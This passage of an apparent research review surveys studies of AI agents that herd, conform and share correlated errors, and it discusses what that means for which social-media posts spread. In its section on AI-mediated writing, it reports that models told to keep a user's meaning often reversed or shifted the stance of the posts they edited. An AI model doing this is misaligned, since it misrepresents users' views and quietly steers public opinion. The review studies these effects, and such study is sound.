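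Individual models differed greatly. With ranked songs, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while small model Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. The table gives correlations between songs' shares for people and seven of the 13 models. The score is from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks.

| Population | Score | Match with independent choices: counts only | Match with independent choices: ranked | Match with first 30 choosers: counts only | Match with first 30 choosers: ranked |
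|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

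Agents with similar tastes would agree even without copying, so a close match with the first 30 choosers is weak evidence of copying by itself. Copying is the likelier explanation when later choices match those of the first 30 better than they match independent choices. When the songs were ranked, later choices matched the first 30 better for people and for all 13 models. When the songs were in random order, that was still the case for every model except GPT-5, but people's later choices matched independent choices better.

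Ranking probably affected people for a reason unrelated to popularity. Even when a list was in random order, people mostly picked songs near the top, whereas most models chose fairly evenly from the whole list. Some of the apparent human herding in the ranked worlds may therefore be a habit of starting at the top, so Hashemi and colleagues think the four-to-one ratio is more likely too low than too high. The nine-to-one ratio avoids this problem, but people saw those songs in a grid while the agents saw a list.

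Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by splitting each world's history in half and checking which half was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the second half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation with independent choices rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when visitors saw only counts, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the songs were ranked. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change in the ranked worlds was about zero. A change near zero matters less for a model such as GPT-5, which stayed close to its independent ranking, than for one that moved far from it. Each world had only 720 agents, so the experiment can't show whether the rankings would have corrected themselves in a longer run.

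When counts were visible, recommendations became more concentrated on a few songs. This effect was smaller for reasoning models than for people, and largest for non-reasoning models. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that all songs are equally popular, concentration among people rose by 0.15 with counts only and 0.31 with ranking. The increases were 0.13 and 0.19 for reasoning models, and 0.34 and 0.44 for non-reasoning models.

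The comparison with people is inexact because people heard music and downloaded it, while agents read lyrics and recommended them. People also decided how many songs to sample, while each agent had to pick four. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is still needed to rule out these differences as the cause. Each of their agent populations ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how a population of different models would behave.

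Some of the copying may also have been sensible, because an agent had to choose four songs from 48 titles and the counts summarised the opinions of agents that had read the lyrics. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent pick 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main differences between models remained. Most models' choices were also still clearly linked to independent taste. The experiment shows strong herding, but not necessarily information cascades.

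### Lower thresholds

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, could make a closer comparison because their agents did the same tasks as people. In one experiment, 277 people had chosen between energy policies for capturing carbon, which differed in cost, timing, three other features and the percentage of peers who supported them. In the other, 284 people had chosen between messaging apps that differed in their features and in the percentage of friends already using them. Participants could also reject all the options. Feng and colleagues gave these tasks to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent played one participant, whose age, gender, education and income appeared in the prompt, along with political orientation for the energy task.

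From these choices, they estimated how much each person or agent valued every feature, the social support and the option of changing nothing. The adoption threshold follows from

threshold = (value of changing nothing − value of the option's own features) / weight on social support

Suppose an agent values changing nothing at 2, an app's features at 1, and having all its friends on the app at another 4. The agent will switch once a quarter of its friends have, because (2 − 1)/4 = 25%. Another agent might value having all its friends there only half as much, at 2, but value the features at 1.5. Its threshold is also 25%, because (2 − 1.5)/2 = 25%.

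All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. People's thresholds tended to cluster at the two extremes, with some people willing to adopt with almost no support and others holding out whatever their peers did. Most of the agents' thresholds were near the bottom. Holdouts can stop a cascade from spreading, and a population of agents would have fewer of them.

The two-agent example shows why a low threshold need not mean a strong tendency to copy. For the energy policies, Feng and colleagues calculated how much of an agent's decision depended on peer support, as a share of the importance of all the features together. The share was 13% for people, 51% for GPT-3.5, 32% for Gemini, 30% for Claude and 24% for DeepSeek. For GPT-5 mini it was only 12%, slightly less than for people, yet GPT-5 mini also had lower thresholds than people. It was probably more willing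 to support a policy in the first place. (In the messaging task, all five models gave social support a larger share than people did.)

Feng and colleagues point out that a given rise in support still affected GPT-5 mini's estimated preferences more than it affected people's. But in this kind of statistical model, more consistent choices produce larger estimates for every feature. The result may therefore reflect GPT-5 mini's more consistent choices as well as more attention to the crowd.

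Feng and colleagues then simulated how the policies and apps would spread through 18 real friendship networks of 25 to 1,877 students, drawn from a survey of American schools in 1994–95. They gave some students thresholds estimated from people and the rest thresholds estimated from agents. Each simulation started with 1% of the network as adopters. They ran 155,520 simulations in total, varying the model, the share of agents, the product and the way of choosing the first adopters.

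Adoption rose with the share of AI agents in the network. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network, energy policies got 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and 2.22 times as many people and agents switched to a new messaging app. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, gave peer support the most weight in the energy task, but DeepSeek agents spread energy policies the furthest. Gemini agents spread them the least, although they gave peer support more weight than DeepSeek agents did. In this task, general willingness to adopt seems to have mattered at least as much as herding.

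These simulations treat support from an agent and support from a person as equally persuasive, and they keep the network fixed. The thresholds also come from choices between hypothetical options. An agent that supports a policy in a survey may behave differently when deciding whether to reshare a post about it.

### Following a majority with nothing else to go on

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave a group of agents two meaningless options, "k" and "z", so that the agents had no reason to prefer either. Half the agents started with "k" and half with "z". One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

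In nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing an option closely followed one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the fraction of agents that support the option minus the fraction that oppose it, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues called the majority force. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support an option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, which keeps the split where it is. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. (The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to choose against small majorities.)

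A larger group needs a stronger majority force, β, to reach complete agreement. Once everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of switching at its next turn. In a group of N agents, that means about one switch per round when β is ½ ln N, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But in most models β fell as the group grew, which limited the size of the groups that could agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

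*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for the limit. Agents recognised a large majority, such as 75 to 25, in groups of any size, but became worse at noticing small majorities as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could count the entries in long lists about as well as in short ones, so the agents may have difficulty using the count. A platform that displays totals might remove that difficulty.

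No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show that agents follow majorities more than people do. De Marzo and colleagues compared the group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain (about 150 to 300). People maintain relationships by talking to and remembering one another, which the agents couldn't do.

The meaning of the options also mattered. When De Marzo and colleagues renamed the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that even a unanimous group did not always change their choice. Agents may therefore follow the majority strongly mainly when they have little preference of their own. But De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that conformity can trap agents that behave well alone in a group state that goes against their individual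 preferences. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that removing whatever pushed the group there may not be enough to bring it back.

### Agents that herded less than traders

The 1992 model assumes that the strength of each private signal is known, but nobody knows how much evidence a song title or a policy description gives an agent. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) uses a trading experiment in which the experimenter sets the signals. In the original version, by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), 32 finance professionals each received private information about an asset's value and saw the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

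The agents herded less than the professionals. They traded on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignored their own information because of earlier trades, made up 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the agents were in a cascade, they tended to trade against the market instead of following it. In a different kind of experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that markets of AI traders had weaker price bubbles than human markets.

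The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment copied other traders less than was in their interest. Their written explanations showed that they overlooked what earlier trades revealed about other traders' information. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the agents joined cascades when doing so was profitable, but they were still reluctant to follow the herd.

The trading agents herded less than people, while the agents in the Music Lab experiment herded more. Ability is unlikely to explain this, because the traders ran on older models than many of the Music Lab agents. Two differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. Each trader got an explicit clue about the right answer, whereas a song title gives little evidence of whether the lyrics are good. Copying is also less attractive in a market, because earlier purchases push up the price. A social media post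 usually has no price, and an agent often has no clear evidence about whether it is true, so in these respects deciding whether to reshare it is more like choosing a song than trading.

Agents may not follow even clear evidence if its label is confusing. When Hansen and Lee used "red" for good news about the asset and "green" for bad news, very few of the agents' decisions matched their private information.

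### People and agents in the same group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and agents, in groups of 24, had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the members formed random pairs and each wrote a description. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The agents all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and made up between 0% and 75% of the group.

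| Share of agents | Average similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

Here, people followed others more than the agents did. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than the agents did. In every group that was at least one-third agents, people also moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards theirs. The agents began with similar descriptions and changed them little, so people kept encountering the same kind of wording. In the group with three agents, the final descriptions compared the shape to real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In the group that was 75% agents, the final descriptions listed the shape's parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square". People in that group agreed less with the final description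 than people in the group with three agents did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help a group to agree, a moderate number disrupt it, and a large majority restore agreement around the agents' wording. However, their test statistics imply that they ran only one group at each proportion, and a group can settle on different wording by chance. Repeating the experiment would show whether the dip in agreement at moderate proportions is real. The dip disappeared when one-third of the group ran on a weaker version of the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a final similarity of 0.725 instead of 0.534. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's less consistent wording.

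Participants in this experiment did not know which of their partners were agents. Afterwards, each looked at nine of their past exchanges, guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. Allowing for how similar the descriptions were, willingness was about 0.46 points lower when people thought the partner was an AI. In the group that was 75% agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description from a supposed AI, but that group had only six people, so the reversal needs confirming.

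The ratings can't show that the suspicion caused the reluctance, because people may have guessed "AI" when they disliked a description. A better test would randomly label the same descriptions "human" or "AI". Feng and colleagues also leave open whether suspicion of AI causes reluctance. Their simulations overestimate how much agents amplify the spread of a product if people discount support from agents, but could underestimate it if people trust algorithms more than their friends on some subjects.

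In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed people and agents running on Grok-4-Fast in a grid of 25 positions and asked them whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, the participant at each position read neighbouring answers, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and rewrote it. The final spread of opinion was 0.45 in the all-human network, 0.36 on average in the all-AI networks, and 0.20 in a network that was half human and half AI.

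The low figure for the mixed network is only suggestive, because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks once each. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its average was 0.22 to 0.49, which includes the human result. Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. When they asked agents for their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, the final spread in all-AI networks rose to 0.57, so some of the earlier agreement came from the instruction to find an answer the group would accept.

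### Will stronger models herd less?

In the Music Lab experiment, models with higher scores on the Intelligence Index herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 when songs were ranked and −0.55 when only counts were shown. Hashemi and colleagues expect models to become less vulnerable on simple recommendation tasks as they improve, but they warn that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could have the opposite effect.

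Most of the trend comes from the difference between weak and strong models. There is little sign that a higher score helps among the three highest-scoring models. With ranked songs, their match with independent choices was 0.82 for GPT-5, 0.83 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With counts only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the three but the worst match, at 0.74.

Reasoning may help separately from general ability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.1, used without reasoning, had nearly the same ability score, but with ranked songs, R1's match with independent choices was 0.63 and V3.1's was 0.32. However, GPT-5 nano also reasoned and had the same ability score as R1, and its match was only 0.39. Reasoning doesn't make a model ignore popularity, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every reasoning log from the influence worlds.

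The results for energy policies also suggest that newer models may copy less. Peer support accounted for 51% of GPT-3.5's decision and 12% of GPT-5 mini's. If so, Baumann and Starnini's measurements of a weaker model may overstate how strongly newer agents follow the crowd.

De Marzo and colleagues found the reverse, that more capable models follow majorities more strongly. The two results are compatible. When the options are meaningless, an agent has only other agents' choices to go on, and weaker models use that information less consistently. But a more capable model may be better at weighing its own judgement against the crowd when it can judge the options itself. If so, stronger agents would herd less on posts they can evaluate but might still follow one another closely on posts they can't check.

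None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, but *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did use some newer ones, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It simulated 30 classic social experiments and checked whether changing one condition shifted the simulated group in the same direction as it had shifted people. The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, shifted in the human direction in 66% of runs and in the opposite direction in 21%. In experiments on networks, communication and collective intelligence, the eight models together shifted in the human direction only about one percentage point more often than in the opposite direction.

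These results show that groups of newer agents often react differently from human groups, but not whether they herd more or less than people. Performance also depended heavily on the prompt. GLM-5.3's net score (the share of runs in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction) ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 across paraphrases of the instruction that told it what role to play. Two platforms running the same model could therefore see different amounts of herding if they word the agent's role differently.

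## How alike are the judgements of different AI models?

Besides copying one another, AI agents may share the same biases. Kleinberg and Raghavan raised this concern about algorithms in general in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. They showed that when firms all adopt the scoring rule that looks best to each of them, the overall results can be worse than if they had relied on independent, noisier judgements.

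Agents that all run on one model can be expected to make similar judgements. It is less clear how much more independent their judgements are when the agents run on models from different companies.

### How to measure shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, because both are right on at least that many. To avoid this effect, researchers often look only at the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the wrong answers match.

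Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and are both wrong on 20 of them. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would choose the same one about a third of the time, on six or seven of the 20. If they choose the same one on 12, their agreement rate when both are wrong is 60%, nearly twice the chance rate.

Wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen, though. Asked to choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a model that errs will probably pick Sydney. If two unrelated models each pick Sydney in 80% of their wrong answers and split the rest evenly between Melbourne and Perth, they will give the same answer 66% of the time when both are wrong.

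This measure doesn't work for a choice between resharing a post and skipping it. There is only one way to be wrong, so two agents that are both wrong always match. What matters then is whether they are wrong about the same posts. If each agent errs on a fraction q of posts, and both err on a fraction b, then

error correlation = (b − q²) / (q − q²)

The error correlation is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same posts. In the earlier case, agents are right 70% of the time, share one signal on half of all posts and judge the rest independently. Any two of them are both wrong on 19.5% of posts, compared with 9% if they were independent, so their error correlation is 0.5. The majority of 101 such agents is wrong 15% of the time. The majority of five independent agents would be wrong 16% of the time and that of seven 13%, so the effective number of judgements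 among the 101 is about six.

### Wrong answers that match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

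When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Some of the closest pairs were related models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version of the other's design that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the closest pair that Kim and colleagues single out, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, came from different companies, with no publicly stated link that the researchers knew of. These two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions.

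More accurate models also made more similar errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. This may be because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. An operator who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

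Models are also poor at detecting errors they share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. An agent that checks other agents' posts could miss false claims for the same reason.

### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that nobody can call models too alike without first deciding how alike independent models would be. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the 2021 paper.) Such a description of independent behaviour is called a null model. Kim and colleagues' null model treats all wrong options as equally likely. Jo and colleagues used one that also allows for the difficulty of each question:

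chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a is how much a model's ability matters on that question, and Φ converts the total into a probability.

Models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and every model gets 90% of those right. The other half are hard, and every model gets 30% right. Within each half, the models err independently. Each model is then wrong on 40% of questions, and any two models are both wrong on 25%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent overall. The differences in difficulty alone produce an error correlation of 0.375.

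When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with difficulty included, the correlations shrank sharply. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean that the models were never very alike. But the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common. The correlation between them almost vanished, then reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 near-identical programs for predicting people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a null model with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

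Jo and colleagues reached different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain the split. They count this as real monoculture. On HELM, the models were too similar in origin for them to tell whether there was real monoculture.

The dispute matters less for a crowd of agents than it might seem. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority vote of 101 agents would be right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every hard one. The majority would therefore be wrong half the time, more often than a single agent, even though the models share no flaw beyond finding the same questions hard. The null model matters more for choosing a remedy, since adding a different AI model can help only if it finds different questions hard.

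### Forecasts, and the people who might copy them

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a Yes on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions that the models had probably seen answered in their training data. Spiro concludes that the three act like "a single oracle with noise", and cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

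The figure of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0, so both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Two random number generators that draw forecasts evenly between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions resolved Yes. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and No, and do the same for people on the same questions. Clearer evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

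Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the true outcome. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the true outcome, the models' remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

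The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. Their error score was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). People who know less about a subject may rely on a model more.

### Posts that drift the same way

Agents on a social network may also write alike. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that code from a model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or making the model's word choices more random did not fix this.

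Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models change the opinion in a post when they help to write it. They asked nine models from five families to turn human-written arguments into posts and to improve human-written posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, then used a set of classifiers to score how far each text was for or against the topic.

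Sometimes the new post ended up on the other side. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the nine models.

| Topic | Texts against that became posts in favour | Texts in favour that became posts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–3% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 15–33% | 0.8–2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2% | 11–23% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
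| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |

On nine of the 13 topics, the direction in which a model reversed more texts was the same for all nine models. On the other four (atheism, cloning, school uniforms and Donald Trump), at least one model went against the rest. If each of the five model families had picked its direction by tossing a coin, all five would have agreed on fewer than one topic on average. Posts that stayed on the same side usually shifted too, and the models tended to shift them alike.

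The same classifiers scored all the models, so if the classifiers lean one way, the models could appear to share that lean. The classifiers were right about only 82% of human-written posts on feminism. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models an ideological viewpoint, the shifts changed as expected, which suggests that the classifiers detected real differences in opinion. The size of the shift also varied between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed 19% of the posts against feminism, and Gemma 3 12B reversed 61%.

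A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it edited posts. The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked for a statement, but most of them made other people's posts less favourable to it. A platform that surveyed its agents' opinions could therefore misjudge which way they slant the posts they pass on.

### Where the likeness comes from

**Training data.** Most large models learn from much the same public text. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse mathematically what happens when several models learn from one dataset. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and every model trained on it may then fail on such cases. If three models each had their own 1,000 examples, the chance that all three datasets lacked the rare kind would be 5%. Training again on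 the same data can't supply a missing example, although it can help when a failure depends on randomness in the training process. The analysis covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it explains how shared data can cause shared errors but doesn't show how much it does so in language models.

**Developers and architectures.** Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, they estimated that sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, much less than high accuracy did. These are statistical associations, and models from one developer usually also share training data.

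Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers, a step called post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models from ten developers before and after post-training. Each model read a job advertisement and two applicants' profiles, then chose one applicant to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age.

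After post-training, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38, excluding the effects of race, gender and age. The correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Bone and colleagues think the models agreed more mainly because they got better at recognising the stronger applicant, since qualifications explained 17% of the variation in post-trained models' choices and 9% in base models'. But post-training also lowered the callback rate for older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with decreases in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants that at least nine models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

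Base models did not agree closely, which suggests that agreement among post-trained models comes mainly from post-training rather than from shared training text. But base models also choose more erratically, which could hide a common leaning.

A shared prompt can give many agents the same bias, whatever their models learned in training. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that uses the model Grok and a prompt X has published. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran that prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. One of the prompt's four guidelines asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Removing that guideline shrank the gap by about 20 points, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

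Shared agent software and news feeds could also make agents' judgements more alike. If agents on different models use the same search tool, or the same program selects which parts of a thread they read, they will base their judgements on the same evidence. An error in that evidence can then mislead them all. Tests that give every model identical text can't measure how much this adds to the similarity, because they hold the evidence fixed.

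### Do models reshare the same posts?

A direct way to compare models' judgements is to show several models the same posts, ask each whether it would reshare them, and count how often each pair makes the same choice. No such measurement has turned up so far. Baumann and Starnini measured sharing decisions in great detail, but for only one model.

The study closest to this question is *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It asked four models from different developers how likely a social media user would be to reshare each of 500 fact-checked news items, with and without its picture. Adding a picture raised the resharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. All four models were more willing to reshare items with pictures, and the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL and smallest in Claude 3 Haiku.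 The models therefore had a weakness in common, but this doesn't show whether they would have reshared the same items.

Other tasks show that models can agree closely when a choice is easy. In a content moderation task in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), four models compared offensive posts in pairs. When one slur was clearly worse, each model picked the post containing it at least 98% of the time, so any two models must have agreed on at least 96% of those pairs. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gave models a history of past choices and asked them to pick a convention. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each made the same choice as a Gemini model about 95% of the time. Different models may therefore respond to a crowd in much the same way, at least when the history clearly favours one option.

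Agents that agree about facts will also agree about what to reshare only if they reshare what they believe, and people often don't. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) analysed three surveys in which the rank correlation between believing a false claim and being willing to share it was between 0.34 and 0.61. When language models answered as if they were the same respondents, belief and sharing were more closely related. If agents also behave this way when they post for themselves, models that make the same factual mistake will tend to spread the same false posts.

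## How do shared biases change which posts spread?

When agents misjudge the same posts, a large number of reshares is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, and a few posts can spread widely even if agents rarely reshare anything. The simple calculations in this section use made-up numbers to show why. Except in the calculations where agents decide in turn, they don't see one another's choices, so they agree because of shared bias rather than copying.

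### How many opinions are 10,000 agents worth?

Suppose that N agents judge the same posts and each is wrong about a fraction q of them. On some posts, more than a fraction q of the agents will be wrong, and on others fewer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this fraction, which measures how much it changes from post to post, when the average error correlation between agents is ρ:

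variance = q(1 − q)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For n independent agents, the variance is q(1 − q)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective number of independent agents, n, is 10,000/2,000.8, or about five. For a million agents, n would still be about five, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

When agents share biases, a high reshare count is much weaker evidence that a post is good. Suppose that half of all posts are good, and that each agent judges 70% of posts correctly and reshares those it thinks are good. If the agents are independent and 6,000 of 10,000 reshare a post, it is almost certainly good, because a bad post would get about 3,000 reshares. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, bad posts often get far more than 3,000. Assuming the share of agents misled by each post follows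 a beta distribution, a post with 6,000 reshares is then only 66% likely to be good, which is less reliable than a single agent's 70% accuracy. A post with 9,000 reshares is 97% likely to be good.

The formula describes how much the count varies, which is related to how often the majority is wrong but doesn't determine it. In the beta distribution example, the majority is wrong about 18% of posts, while five independent agents would be wrong about 16%. If the 10,000 agents instead share one signal on a fifth of posts and judge the rest independently, the correlation is still 0.2, but the majority is wrong about only 6%. This is also why the 101 agents with a correlation of 0.5 were worth about six judgements by majority vote but two by the formula.

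*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

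Some of this correlation could come from hard questions, as Jo and colleagues argued about other tests. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, rather than by the models' own errors. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06. Most of the correlation therefore came from questions that the models got wrong more often than people's disagreement would suggest.

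The panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, with ten AI judges worth 3.5 independent ones and 16 worth 4.7. The limit of 1/ρ applies only if the average correlation stays the same as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) replaces ρ with cN^(−β), with constants c and β. If β is zero, this is the formula above. If β is 0.5 and c is 0.2, 10,000 agents are worth 476 independent ones, and the number keeps rising as more join. That requires each new agent to contribute something different, which another copy of the same model is unlikely to do.

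### A few posts that take off

Shared bias also changes how far posts spread. If each reshare reaches 20 agents that have not seen the post, and each of them reshares it with probability 0.04, then R is 20 × 0.04, or 0.8. The average post gets five shares in total, and no post spreads widely.

Now suppose the agents all favour the same 10% of posts, resharing those with probability 0.13 and the other 90% with probability 0.03. The average is still 0.04, but R is 2.6 for the favoured posts, and about nine in ten of them take off. R is 0.6 for the rest. Someone who shows one agent 1,000 random posts will count about 40 reshares in either population, so they can't detect the risk from a single agent's average sharing rate.

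Even a complete record of one agent's habits wouldn't show whether posts can take off in its population. Imagine a third population in which each agent has its own favoured tenth of posts, chosen independently. Each agent still reshares its favoured posts with probability 0.13 and the others with probability 0.03, as in the second population. But the agents that see any given post now have different favourites, so their average chance of resharing it is 0.04, R is again 0.8, and no post takes off. To tell the second and third populations apart, a researcher would have to show the same posts to many agents and look for posts that an unusually large number of them reshare.

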